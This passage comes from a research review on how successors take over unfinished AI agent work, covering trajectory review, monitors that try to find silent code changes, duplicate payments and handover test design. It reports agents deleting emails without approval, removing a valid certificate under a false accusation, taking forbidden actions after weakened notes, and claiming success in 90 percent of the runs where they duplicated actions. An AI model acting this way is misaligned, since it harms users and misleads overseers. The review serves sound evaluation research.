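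On 121 of the 122 trajectories, the procedure caught 76 percent of the faulty submissions but also rejected 66 percent of the sound ones. On a further 59 trajectories by Gemini, the figures were 80 and 67 percent. Both catch rates overstate how well the procedure detects faults, because they include empty submissions, which contain no changes. These made up about 15 of the 89 faulty submissions in the main set. Without them, the catch rate is about 72 percent, only slightly above the 66 percent false alarm rate. A successor who relied on this procedure would discard most of the sound work they inherited, and where faults are rarer than in this set, nearly all of their rejections could be mistakes.

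The main difficulty was a shortage of usable checks. The first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 cases. About 15 of these were empty submissions, so the automatic inspection and the generated tests together decided only about 21 of more than 100 actual patches. The other 85 cases went to the Llama model, which produced 19 of the 21 false alarms, although it had made almost no mistakes when it had the official results. Increasing the number of votes from five to eleven changed the share of correct decisions by only one to three points on average. This is good evidence that a lack of independent checks limited the reviewers more than any difficulty in using them.

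Failing a generated test was also stronger evidence about a patch than passing one. Rejecting a patch that failed was right 82 percent of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30 percent of the time. About 30 percent of the non-empty submissions were sound anyway, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was sound. These percentages come from very few patches, but one Django case shows why a pass proves less than a failure. The generated test failed on the original code and passed on the patched code, as it should, but it covered only part of the required behaviour. The patch failed the official tests, which covered the rest.

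On an unfinished project, even a failed test may only mean that the predecessor hadn't reached that part of the work. Successors would have better checks if someone wrote them before the work began, as with Anthropic's feature list. The checks would be more independent still if the agent doing the work had no part in writing them.

### What the trajectory adds to the finished code

Seeing the full trajectory barely helped Guo and colleagues' reviewers, but these were weak models that had to give a single verdict. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted how many known problems it found. A diff lists the lines that a patch adds and removes.

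Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 solutions. Hardly any public projects have both an agent's trajectory and detailed comments from human reviewers, so Luo and colleagues had a language model compare each solution with a correct reference solution and list the problems it found, 882 in total. The same method recovered 81 percent of human reviewers' comments on 100 older pull requests, where the model compared the first version of each with the version the project accepted.

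The reviewer could always inspect the patch and the project's files. In addition, it got the trajectory in one of five ways or not at all:

- **Full trajectory:** the complete record, with no guidance on how to use it.
- **Messages only:** what the user and the agent wrote, without the agent's tool calls or their results.
- **Selected signals:** the reviewer reads the full trajectory first and notes whatever seems useful before it looks at the code.
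- **Evidence map:** before looking at the code, the reviewer turns the trajectory into a list of questions, each with the step that prompted it, a place in the code and a way to check.
- **Code first:** the reviewer forms its own view of the code, then uses the trajectory to challenge that view.

| What the reviewer had | Known problems found | Problems behind failed tasks found | Median cost per review |
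|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.03% | 22.90% | $0.36 to $0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.87% | not reported | not reported |
| Messages only | 29.03% | 30.81% | $0.45 to $0.60 |
| Selected signals | 27.83% | 31.65% | $0.60 to $0.91 |
| Evidence map | 30.35% | 40.40% | $1.13 to $2.06 |
| Code first | 27.08% | 32.49% | $0.71 to $1.06 |

The percentages are averages over six combinations of coding agent and review software. The full trajectory helped in four of these, and in the other two the reviewer found three fewer problems altogether. The gain may have been small partly because the reviewer opened only about a tenth of the trajectory's text. The reviewer did best with the evidence map, especially on the problems that had made a solution fail its task, although there were only 51 of these. Even with the map, the reviewer missed about 70 percent of all known problems.

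One review shows how a trajectory can help. The task was to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects and lets users register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote that it would add a separate conversion route and that users' own functions would still work. To test this claim, the reviewer registered a function that always returns 999 and ran the new route. It returned 1, so the new route was ignoring the user's function. The reviewer knew what to test from the agent's message, but had to run the code to find that the claim was false. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the reviewer had turned testimony into grounded evidence.

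The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the trajectory, because the reviewer with only the diff got no description of the task, while all the others could read the user's request in the trajectory. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the user wanted. That would also help explain why the messages alone did nearly as well as the much more expensive evidence map. A successor normally knows the task already, so they may gain less from the rest of the record than these figures suggest.

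Luo and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms. They argue that a comment that matches no known problem may still be right, because the list of known problems is incomplete. The reviewer made about 1,990 comments with the evidence map and 1,950 with only the diff, so it didn't find more problems with the map just by commenting more. But it's unknown how many of the unmatched comments would have led a successor to repair sound code.

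The results give a little evidence about whether a successor should look at the files before reading the predecessor's account. Reviewers found 27 percent of the known problems when they read the code first and 28 percent when they read the trajectory first and selected signals from it, so there is no reason here to expect that starting with the files will reveal many more faults. The comparison doesn't show which order makes a reviewer less likely to adopt the predecessor's assumptions. In every combination, the diff-only reviewer also found some problems that the evidence map missed, so a successor with enough time could do one review without the record and another with it.

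### Which questions a trajectory can answer

Reviewers want to know more than whether the code has bugs. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven things reviewers look for, seven of them from an earlier study of discussions between programmers. A trajectory directly shows one of these, namely which agent and model did the work and what instructions it had. It can't show who has the specialist knowledge to judge the change, which is also on the list.

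For most of the rest, someone has to interpret clues in the trajectory. If the agent reproduced the problem before changing anything, the change was more likely to be necessary. Edits it later undid show which alternatives it tried. Its searches show whether it looked for other code that depends on what it changed. Its messages contain its reasons, but Estes and colleagues would label these as the agent's explanation so that nobody mistakes them for observed facts.

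They would have software extract such clues into a short summary that cites a step in the trajectory for every item. For tests, the summary would state which ones ran after the agent's last edit, whether they belonged to the project or the agent had written them, and whether the agent changed a test between runs. These details would be useful in any handover record, because "all tests pass" can hide them. However, the software would only confirm that a cited step exists and contains the quoted words, so it might miss a wrong conclusion drawn from a real step.

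Estes and colleagues haven't yet tested the summaries on reviewers. They plan to give reviewers the diff alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted summary, and mainly measure how often they approve incorrect changes. The study would include human reviewers and a decision to accept or reject, both of which Luo and colleagues' experiment lacked.

### Changes that pass every existing test

A successor may run the project's tests, see them all pass and still inherit a program that does the wrong thing. AgentMonBench, a benchmark that Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, includes faults of this kind. It tests whether a model acting as a monitor can find decisions that the user ought to know about, and where the evidence for them is. It has three subsets with 100 cases each:

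- **SpecGAP** concerns gaps in the instructions. The researchers deleted several requirements from a project's description, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining description doesn't settle.
- **SilentSwap** concerns departures from the instructions. The description is complete, but the code does something different in five places.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions with coding agents. The monitor reads the record up to the point where the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision that caused the objection.

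To build SilentSwap, Sun and colleagues had a language model choose a behaviour from a project's description, change the code to alter that behaviour, and write a new test that could tell the two versions apart. They kept a change only if the project's existing tests passed both before and after it, while the new test passed before it and failed afterwards. They then put five changes into the same project and confirmed that each new test failed only when its own change was present. In their illustration, a program that scores answers by counting exact matches is changed to also count answers with a similar meaning, so its scores mean something different even though it still runs and passes its existing tests.

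The shop's swapped order dates are a similar fault, since a test that only checks for valid dates would pass.

Eight models acted as monitors. Each was given either the original material or a version organised by a program that Sun and colleagues call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. The program groups related pieces of code or steps of a session, links them to one another, and keeps a reference to the source of each. It uses no language model and does not judge what is wrong. The table gives the monitors' average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

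| Subset | Identifying the problem, original material | Identifying the problem, organised evidence | Locating the evidence, original material | Locating the evidence, organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

In SilentSwap, organising the evidence raised the monitor's score for finding the right lines of code by 0.15, but its score for understanding what had changed by only 0.03. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a fixed rule calculated the first and two language models graded the second. But the same models also graded whether the monitor named the right location, and that score rose by 0.09. Organised evidence seems to help a monitor find the right place more reliably than it helps the monitor understand what is wrong there. This fits Guo and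 colleagues' finding that structure alone doesn't separate faulty work from sound work.

Scores also varied widely between models, which the averages don't reflect. With organised evidence, Kimi K3 scored 0.73 for understanding the silent changes, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored 0.16. Every project in SilentSwap contains five changes, so these scores can't be used to measure how often a monitor would object to a project with none.

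FeedbackTrace is the subset most like a takeover, because the monitor reads an unfinished session without seeing what comes next. In one example, the agent's clean-up routine risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. For three of the monitors, the share of sessions in which they cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell as sessions got longer, from 67 percent in the shortest third to 42 percent in the longest. Organised evidence raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 points. The correct answers come from users' objections, though, so the subset leaves out bad decisions that no user noticed.

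Sun and colleagues also connected their program to the coding agent Codex for five research tasks. In one, checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because the software had reused stored replies. With the program, Codex found this and told the user that the live connection remained untested. Five selected cases can't show how often this would work, but this one shows successors that a check can pass without testing what it was meant to test.

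### Judging work that has no tests

Many projects have no tests that could settle whether the work is sound. If an agent has spent two days on a research project, its successor has to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the plan makes sense. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

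Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

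The models had to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, and the other 18 scored no higher than chance could explain. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would be right 77 percent of the time.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so the best of 19 models could have reached 60 percent by luck. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, because it improved when it was allowed to reason for longer, from 48 to 60 percent when comparing two proposals and from 46 to 58 percent when scoring them one at a time.

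Some of the models' mistakes have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. A successor might make a similar mistake by checking whether a plan fits the request but not whether the plan is good.

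Human judgment is also a less reliable standard than a test result. Before the discussions, and without selection for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Anthropic explains that because the right answer is otherwise unclear, the project looked for cases in which people agree. The estimate of 77 percent therefore applies to unusually clear cases. Two competent people who take over the same research project may well disagree about whether to continue it.

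A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the reader pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection is fair, especially for a successor, who can read the relevant papers and look at early results before deciding. The benchmark is better evidence about quick first impressions than about considered judgments.

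Choosing the better of two proposals also differs from judging whether one of them is sound, since both could be sound or both flawed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses soundness more directly. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled with the conference reviewers' soundness scores. These labels still depend on human opinion, but the reviewers saw the finished paper instead of only a plan.

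Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models and experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time for experiments as the best human attempt to reach the same result. With only eight problems, however, the true advantage could be anywhere from 1.15-fold to more than fourfold.

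TasteVal used different models from *TASTE* and fixed the research problem in advance, so the contrast doesn't prove that feedback from experiments made the difference. The contrast does suggest that a successor who doubts an inherited research plan should run a small experiment, if the plan allows one, before asking a model to judge it.

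## Continuing without repeating or damaging finished work

A successor who has judged the inherited work correctly can still do harm while finishing it. Suppose Dana takes over the shop's database and knows that eight tables are ready and that the emails have gone out. She could rerun the whole script and send the emails again, as Ben did. She could rewrite a sound table she finds untidy, or renumber the orders although the owner had decided to keep the old numbers. She could also delete the old database, which the owner had told everyone to leave alone until the new one was in use. Some of these mistakes are much easier to fix than others.

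### What a successor can and cannot undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a job, separates the agent's own context from the outside world. Software can always return the context to an earlier point by deleting what came later. Changes to the outside world are harder to undo. Reading a file changes nothing and a file edit can be reversed, but a sent email can't, and refunding a customer who paid twice doesn't erase the fact that they did.

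Even ordinary file editing can have effects beyond the edited files. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a platform on which agents edit a temporary copy of the files, so a crashed agent's edits disappear. This protection doesn't cover database changes, software installations or scripts that run automatically after an edit, so restoring a project's folder may not return everything to how it was at the checkpoint.

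The hardest case is an action with an unknown outcome. If a request to charge a customer times out, the charge may have failed, gone through without a confirmation, or still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on such cases in a simulation of six services, including billing and email. The strongest models usually checked what had happened before they retried. When the check could show the outcome, they duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs.

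More careful checking can't fully solve this. If a request will take two hours to arrive, the agent can't tell before then that it is delayed and not lost. An agent that would retry a lost request within two hours will therefore also retry the delayed one and charge the customer twice. Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the service recognise a repeat and carry out the action only once. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried. A successor can reuse a key only if the predecessor wrote it down, so a handover record should include the key for every request whose outcome is uncertain. The predecessor's final report is a poor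 substitute for this record, because agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs in which they duplicated something.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied failures that arose naturally in recorded runs. For example, an agent might write code that adds a product to a cart, saves an address and places an order. If the order fails, the first two steps have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the code and tries again. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent then did harm that remained at the end of the run, or about one case in four when weighted to represent the whole collection. Twenty of the 30 involved a repeated action, four involved deleting a user's data, and six involved a new mistake such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor that checked only for repeated calls missed most of the harm in the wider sample.

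In these runs, the same agent carried on after its own failure, almost always in a simulated shop, and few of the models were recent, so the one-in-four figure is weak evidence of how often today's successors would do harm. But a newcomer knows even less than that agent about which steps took effect, and the workflow software may also repeat steps itself. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports a test in which researchers killed a two-task workflow at each point where it saved its progress. At all four points before the end, resuming the workflow reran completed work.

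### Finding the evidence and continuing from it

HSC-Bench (Li et al., October 2026) tests separately whether a successor can find relevant evidence and whether it continues properly from what is already settled. In 300 tasks about real coding problems, GPT-5 worked for ten steps, and the successor then had to name the relevant files and lines. A perfect score is 1, and the score combines the share of named lines that are relevant with the share of relevant lines that the successor named.

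The other 739 tasks are synthetic and ask the successor to continue:

- In 205 conversations, it has to keep earlier choices while updating facts that the user has changed.
- In 386 order-service tasks, it has to deal with further requests after steps such as an address change, without repeating them.
- In 148 file-work tasks, it has to report the progress of an unfinished coding job, including failed attempts and files it must not edit.

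Six models took over using either the end of the transcript or a structured record of the same length written by GPT-4.1. For the continuation tasks, the models also worked from the full history.

| Successor | Finding code: transcript end / structured record | Mean continuation score: transcript end / structured record / full history | Tasks with every criterion met: transcript end / structured record / full history |
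|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 89.7 / 92.8 / 94.5 | 44.7% / 52.1% / 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.12 / 0.26 | 87.2 / 91.1 / 92.8 | 41.1% / 50.2% / 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.03 / 0.19 | 85.3 / 89.5 / 92.7 | 35.0% / 47.2% / 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.09 / 0.25 | 86.7 / 89.8 / 92.4 | 36.7% / 47.2% / 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.15 / 0.26 | 78.0 / 85.8 / 90.7 | 30.7% / 42.9% / 53.9% |
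| Kimi K2 | 0.03 / 0.19 | 82.8 / 79.5 / 88.9 | 27.5% / 36.5% / 42.2% |

Each continuation task has between 8 and 17 criteria. The mean score gives partial credit, while the last column counts only tasks that met every criterion. A successor that met 16 of 17 criteria in every conversation would average 94 and complete none of them. The mean can be badly misleading about safety, because a successor that repeated a finished address change but reported everything correctly could still score 90 on that task. If the repeated step were a payment, nine correct fields in a report wouldn't make up for the mistake.

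Many criteria in the stricter measure concern the wording or completeness of a report. Even when GPT-5.4 received the expected state directly, it met every criterion in only 85.3 percent of tasks. With one more criterion, about how the successor reported the order's status, five of the six models appeared to do worse with the structured record instead of better, although chance could explain four of these losses. GPT-5.4's score of 52.1 percent therefore doesn't mean that it did harm in the other tasks.

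The models that were best at finding evidence were not the best at continuing the work. With the structured record, Claude and Gemini led in finding code, and GPT-5.4 came fourth. GPT-5.4 led in continuing the work, where Gemini came fifth. Someone who chooses a successor by how well it finds the relevant files could easily pick the wrong model.

Some successors also repeated an operation that the record listed as complete. In one task, the address change was done and only the final report remained, but Qwen changed the address again and never submitted the report. Li and colleagues found that such repeats were rare in 19 tasks where both kinds of record clearly stated that the change was complete. Across the six models, successors with the structured record repeated it in 2 of 114 attempts, and successors with the transcript never did.

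The structured record raised the share of order-service reports that correctly listed completed actions from 77 to 87 percent. With or without it, about 95 percent of attempts stayed within the limit of one address change. Successors knew more about what was finished but didn't repeat it noticeably less often, though there was little room for improvement. The file-work tasks are graded only on a report, so they can't show whether a successor would damage sound files.

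### Correct work that comes under suspicion

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when finished work is wrongly blamed for a later problem. Each of its 365 tasks involves work known to be correct. In some tasks the agent inherits the work with saved evidence supporting it, and in others it does the work itself first. The accusation comes from a message, a planted document, the project's standing notes, a misleading log or the agent's own muddled notes. It doesn't suggest a fix, and the agent can't access the fact that would refute it, which may be in another company's system, for example. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

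In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would cut off secure connections, but removed it anyway. The researchers measured the harm by running a fixed set of events on the final state, in this case 60 attempts to connect securely, which all fail without the certificate.

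All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs, ranging from 12.5 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2 percent. When the stronger models damaged correct work, they had usually already found the evidence that supported it. Accusations in the project's notes were particularly likely to lead to damage. In 39.7 percent of the runs with such accusations, the agent accepted the blame and made the harmful change.

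Mao and colleagues conclude that agents protect work they have just finished less well than inherited work, because they made less use of the evidence for it. But the average harm was about one point lower on a 100-point scale for the agents' own work, so whether the work was inherited seems to have made little difference to the harm.

A simple rule told agents not to reverse verified work without new evidence that they could check. It cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9 to 13.2 percent for two of the models. However, every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have had a perfect score. The results can't show how many justified repairs the rule would prevent.

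Out-of-date notes can also do damage. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction files specified conventions that differed from the working code's. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code left the existing code alone and pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but usually still followed the file in new code. The rewrites stopped when the agents were told to follow the code wherever it conflicted with the file. That instruction could mislead a successor whose predecessor had only begun to replace an old convention, because the notes would then be right and most of the code out of date.

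Agents often change code that needs no repair. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 real bug reports for bugs that had already been fixed. Depending on the model, the agents changed the program anyway in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

A handover test has to penalise needless edits. Such an edit may pass all the code's tests and still give the next person more code to understand, and it may introduce a hidden fault. The handover test also needs some sound projects, for the same reason that tests of auditors need sound runs.

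Penalising only needless edits would encourage agents to leave faulty code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first and leave the code alone if it was already fixed. The share of fixed programs it rightly left unchanged rose from 60.5 to 88.5 percent. But on 150 tasks with a faulty earlier repair, the share it wrongly left unchanged also rose, from 77.3 to 93.6 percent.

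### Decisions and limits that get lost

A successor may exceed its permission because the limit is missing from the record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the software summarised the conversation. Afterwards, when the user told it to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A clear record helps, but it would be safer if the software also blocked deletions until the user approved them.

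*The Missing Boundary* (2026) found an even sharper contrast. Agents never overstepped the user's limits when a summary preserved them, but did so in 87 percent of runs when the summary left them out. The comparison covered only four areas, which the researchers describe as "high-yield", so 87 percent is unlikely to be typical. The difference does suggest that omitting the limits caused the violations, rather than summarizing itself.

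Handover notes can also mention a limit but make it sound optional. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handover notes call the approval "a formality", and the next agent mentions that it is missing but asks to send the document anyway. In one set of tests with weakened notes, agents chose a forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time. The rate fell to zero when the notes again stated that approval was missing, who could give it, that work had to stop until then, and what to do in the meantime. The high initial rate was partly due to the set-up, because the agents had been told that the notes were authoritative and that caveats alone were no reason to stop.

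Keeping limits in a separate list may be the simplest protection. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ordinary summaries preserved only 17 percent of these limits on average, while a separate list preserved over 90 percent. Settled decisions, such as keeping the shop's old order numbers, could go in the same list.

### Whether to continue, repair, roll back, restart or ask

Once a successor understands the state of the work, the best choice depends on where the fault is, what they can undo, and what they are allowed to do.

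| Option | When it is right | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Independent checks support the work, and the remaining steps are within the successor's permission | Building on a fault that the checks missed |
| Repair | The successor can demonstrate the fault and knows what depends on it | Damaging sound work |
| Roll back | The fault entered at a known point, an earlier checkpoint exists, and the successor can deal with any later outside effects | Losing good work, or assuming that a payment or message has disappeared too |
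| Restart | The plan itself is wrong or the work is too tangled to trust, and the successor can do the job alone | Repeating outside effects or the original mistake |
| Stop and ask | Permission is missing, or a mistake would be hard to undo and the deciding fact is out of reach | Delay |

A mistake can be hard to repair when it looks like a finished solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 8.7 percent of tasks when it started from a faulty earlier repair, compared with 27.3 percent when it started the same tasks from the original code. This favours removing a bad repair before trying again, at least if the successor can tell it is bad. It also fits the earlier finding that restarting short coding tasks can be cheaper and more successful.

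Notes about a repair also need to be accurate. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), agents recovered from an error 50.1 percent of the time with the original record, but only 43.7 percent when the record falsely listed the correction as done. A truthful note that gave the correct value and left the error visible raised recovery to 65.8 percent.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rolling back an agent's work after a failure. The method looks for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure and restores that state, but keeps lessons from the abandoned steps. For example, if an agent picked up a key in the kitchen and was then rolled back to an earlier point, it should remember that the kitchen contains a key but not believe that it is still carrying it.

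In simulated science tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, this method succeeded 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent when the agent kept the lessons without rolling back and 69.4 percent when it rolled back without the lessons. Returning to the beginning also did worse than choosing a later checkpoint. But rollback can also make things worse. An older rollback method succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for an agent with no special recovery method.

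Software can restore these simulated worlds completely, but it can rarely undo everything done in a real job. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and rollback of outside effects as rarer still. In most of the failed runs discussed earlier, restoring the agent's own state would not have been enough. Before rolling back or restarting, a successor should therefore list the payments, messages and other outside actions already taken, and make sure the new attempt doesn't repeat them.

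The successor should stop and ask about the disputed certificate, and about any payment that has no key and whose outcome nobody can check yet. A successor that asks about every file hands the job back to the person who delegated it, so a good question names the missing fact and the decision that depends on it. For the certificate, the successor should ask whether the provider has rejected it, and leave it in place until the answer arrives.

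## How to build a handover test of oversight

Nobody has yet run a test in which a newcomer inherits a long project, describes its state, finds what is wrong with it and then finishes it safely. Most parts of such a test already exist in the interrupt-and-resume experiments, the benchmarks for auditors and the hospital trials. The design proposed here combines them and is meant to avoid the problems that made some earlier results hard to interpret.

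### Choosing the checkpoints

Agents first work on ordinary projects that take them many hours or days. A rule written before each run sets when the software stops it, for example after a quarter, half and three quarters of the agent's time budget. The rule should use only what the software can observe at that moment. It can't be "halfway through the run", because nobody who takes over a live project knows how long the run would have lasted.

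At least one stop should come just after the agent has changed something in response to a failed test. In KC and Budathoki's study, successors given only the files needed the most effort at this point. A handover record also helped more here than at other stops, raising the share of solved tasks by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. The files show the changed code but not which test failed or what the agent thought the cause was.

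Before any successor starts, the designers run hidden checks on each checkpoint and record whether the work is unfinished, already complete or broken. They report results for the three groups separately, because a successor can pass the test by doing nothing if the work is already complete.

The agents should use simulated services, because restoring a copy of a project's files doesn't undo an email an agent has sent. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that gives every agent the same stored replies, so that a difference between two runs comes from the planted fault, not the service. In one scenario, the tool replaces a current population figure of about 1.43 billion with an old census figure of 1.21 billion. Stored replies work less well when a successor does something nobody foresaw, so a handover test needs simulated services that keep track of their own state, such as a payment system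 that records which refunds it has sent.

### Pairing each fault with a sound twin

The test pairs every faulty checkpoint with a sound version of the same project at the same point, without the fault. A successor who calls everything faulty will catch every fault but also raise a false alarm on every sound version.

The designers can make such a pair by restarting two copies of the run from an earlier step. In one copy, software replaces the agent's action at that step with a faulty one, such as a command that misreads dates. In the other, software repeats the original action. The agent then carries on to the checkpoint in both.

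Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used similar replays to measure how well models can repair failed runs in a simulated online shop. The model being tested chooses a step and one replacement action, and the original agent then continues five times from that point. As a placebo, the agent also continues five times after its own original action. When the researchers repeated the original action at a random step, the run succeeded 27.7 percent of the time without any correction. Without the placebo, they could have credited these successes to the model's repairs.

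The test should include both faults that enter just before the checkpoint and faults that enter early, with several copies of the early ones. A late fault leaves the twins almost identical, but the agent has built nothing on it. An early fault causes more realistic damage, but the twins may also differ in other ways because the agent made different choices afterwards.

The original agent then continues the work several times from each checkpoint. The fault is too easy to be useful if the agent usually repairs it by itself, and the project is too hard if the agent usually fails even from the sound checkpoint. Canale and Soulis kept failed runs only if the agent succeeded in at most 20 percent of its restarts, and successful runs only if it succeeded in at least 80 percent. Of 143 candidates, 103 met these conditions.

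The designers should collect new continuations to compare successors with an uninterrupted run, rather than reuse these. They used these to select faults that the original agent failed to fix, so reusing them would make the agent look worse than it is.

Each planted fault also needs a hidden check that passes on the sound version and fails on the faulty one, while the tests the successor can see pass on both. Sun and colleagues planted silent changes this way, then had people review the explanation of each change. After two rounds, the reviewers agreed on 468 of 500. The test should also include other faults, such as a missing requirement, a false statement in the notes, and a limit on the agent's permissions that the notes leave out.

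Using twins from the same agent also prevents a supervisor from scoring well by recognising a model's style. This was possible in one part of *ReplayRCA*, where all the failing runs came from three weaker models and 18 of the 25 successful ones came from a stronger model. Canale and Soulis looked for signs that supervisors had done this and found none.

### Who takes over and what they receive

Four kinds of successor take over copies of the same checkpoints: a person new to the project, a person who knows it, a fresh copy of the original model, and a different model. To form the two groups of people, the designers should recruit participants with similar skills and randomly choose half to spend a day on the project before the agent reaches the checkpoint. Otherwise, the people who know the project may do better only because they are better programmers.

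A fresh copy of the original model doesn't necessarily repeat the original's mistakes, though it may share its blind spots. About two-thirds of the failing runs in *ReplayRCA* came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but that model was also one of the two best at supervising the whole set. It wrote an average of 8,660 tokens each time it decided whether to intervene, so the extra reasoning may have helped more than the fresh start.

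Some successors receive only the files, some also receive notes, and others receive the notes and the full trajectory. The notes have to keep the same format, because the format can affect the result. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a prose summary instead of a structured record, its average score for continuing the work was 5.4 points lower. The design could also test whether successors become more independent if they inspect the files before opening the notes.

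Each takeover has three stages:

1. The successor can read files and run checks on a separate copy, but cannot change the project.
2. The successor answers questions about the state of the work and describes any problems they have found.
3. The successor continues, repairs, rolls back, restarts or asks for help, and then writes a final report.

For comparison, the original agent continues the same projects without interruption, and some successors restart them from the original instructions, without the inherited files or notes. The restarts measure how well each kind of successor does without the inherited work. If people finish 70 percent of projects whether they restart or take over, the inherited work has not helped them finish more, though it may have saved them time.

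### Defining the scores

The test reports each ability separately.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the state | Share of questions answered correctly about what is finished, what remains, which outside actions have taken effect, and which decisions and limits apply |
| Catch rate | Share of faulty checkpoints where the successor names the planted fault and its effect before changing anything |
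| False alarm rate | Share of sound twins where the successor reports a fault that does not exist |
| Correct completion | Share of projects that do everything the instructions asked, according to hidden checks and a human review |
| Harmful actions | Number of repeated outside actions, damaged sound parts and exceeded permissions, with each kind counted separately |
| Time and cost | Everything the successor uses, plus the cost of writing the handover record |

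A vague remark such as "the data looks odd" doesn't count as a catch. If a successor reports a fault that nobody planted, a judge who doesn't know which twin the report came from checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the report doesn't count as a false alarm. The human review of the finished project can follow METR's approach and look for problems that automatic tests miss, such as missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation and bad formatting.

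The questions also need checking, because a clever successor might guess the answers. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked the students in their website experiment 12 questions about their own code. To see whether the wording gave away the answers, two other students tried 12 questions without seeing the code. They got 38 percent right, while random guessing would have given 50 percent. Designers of a handover test could likewise try their questions on people who have never seen the project.

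That experiment also supports scoring knowledge and completion separately. Students' programming background and the type of AI tool they used explained about 40 percent of the variation in their answers. Adding how well they completed the website raised this only to 42 percent, so completion is a poor guide to how well someone understands the result.

A takeover counts as safe only if it meets all five of these criteria:

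- The successor completes the remaining work.
- No inherited fault affects the result.
- Every sound part of the project still works.
- No completed outside action happens twice without a good reason.
- The successor stays within the limits on what they may do.

At some checkpoints, the right decision is to stop because permission or an important fact is missing. Graders then check whether the newcomer asks the right person a precise question, instead of applying the first two criteria.

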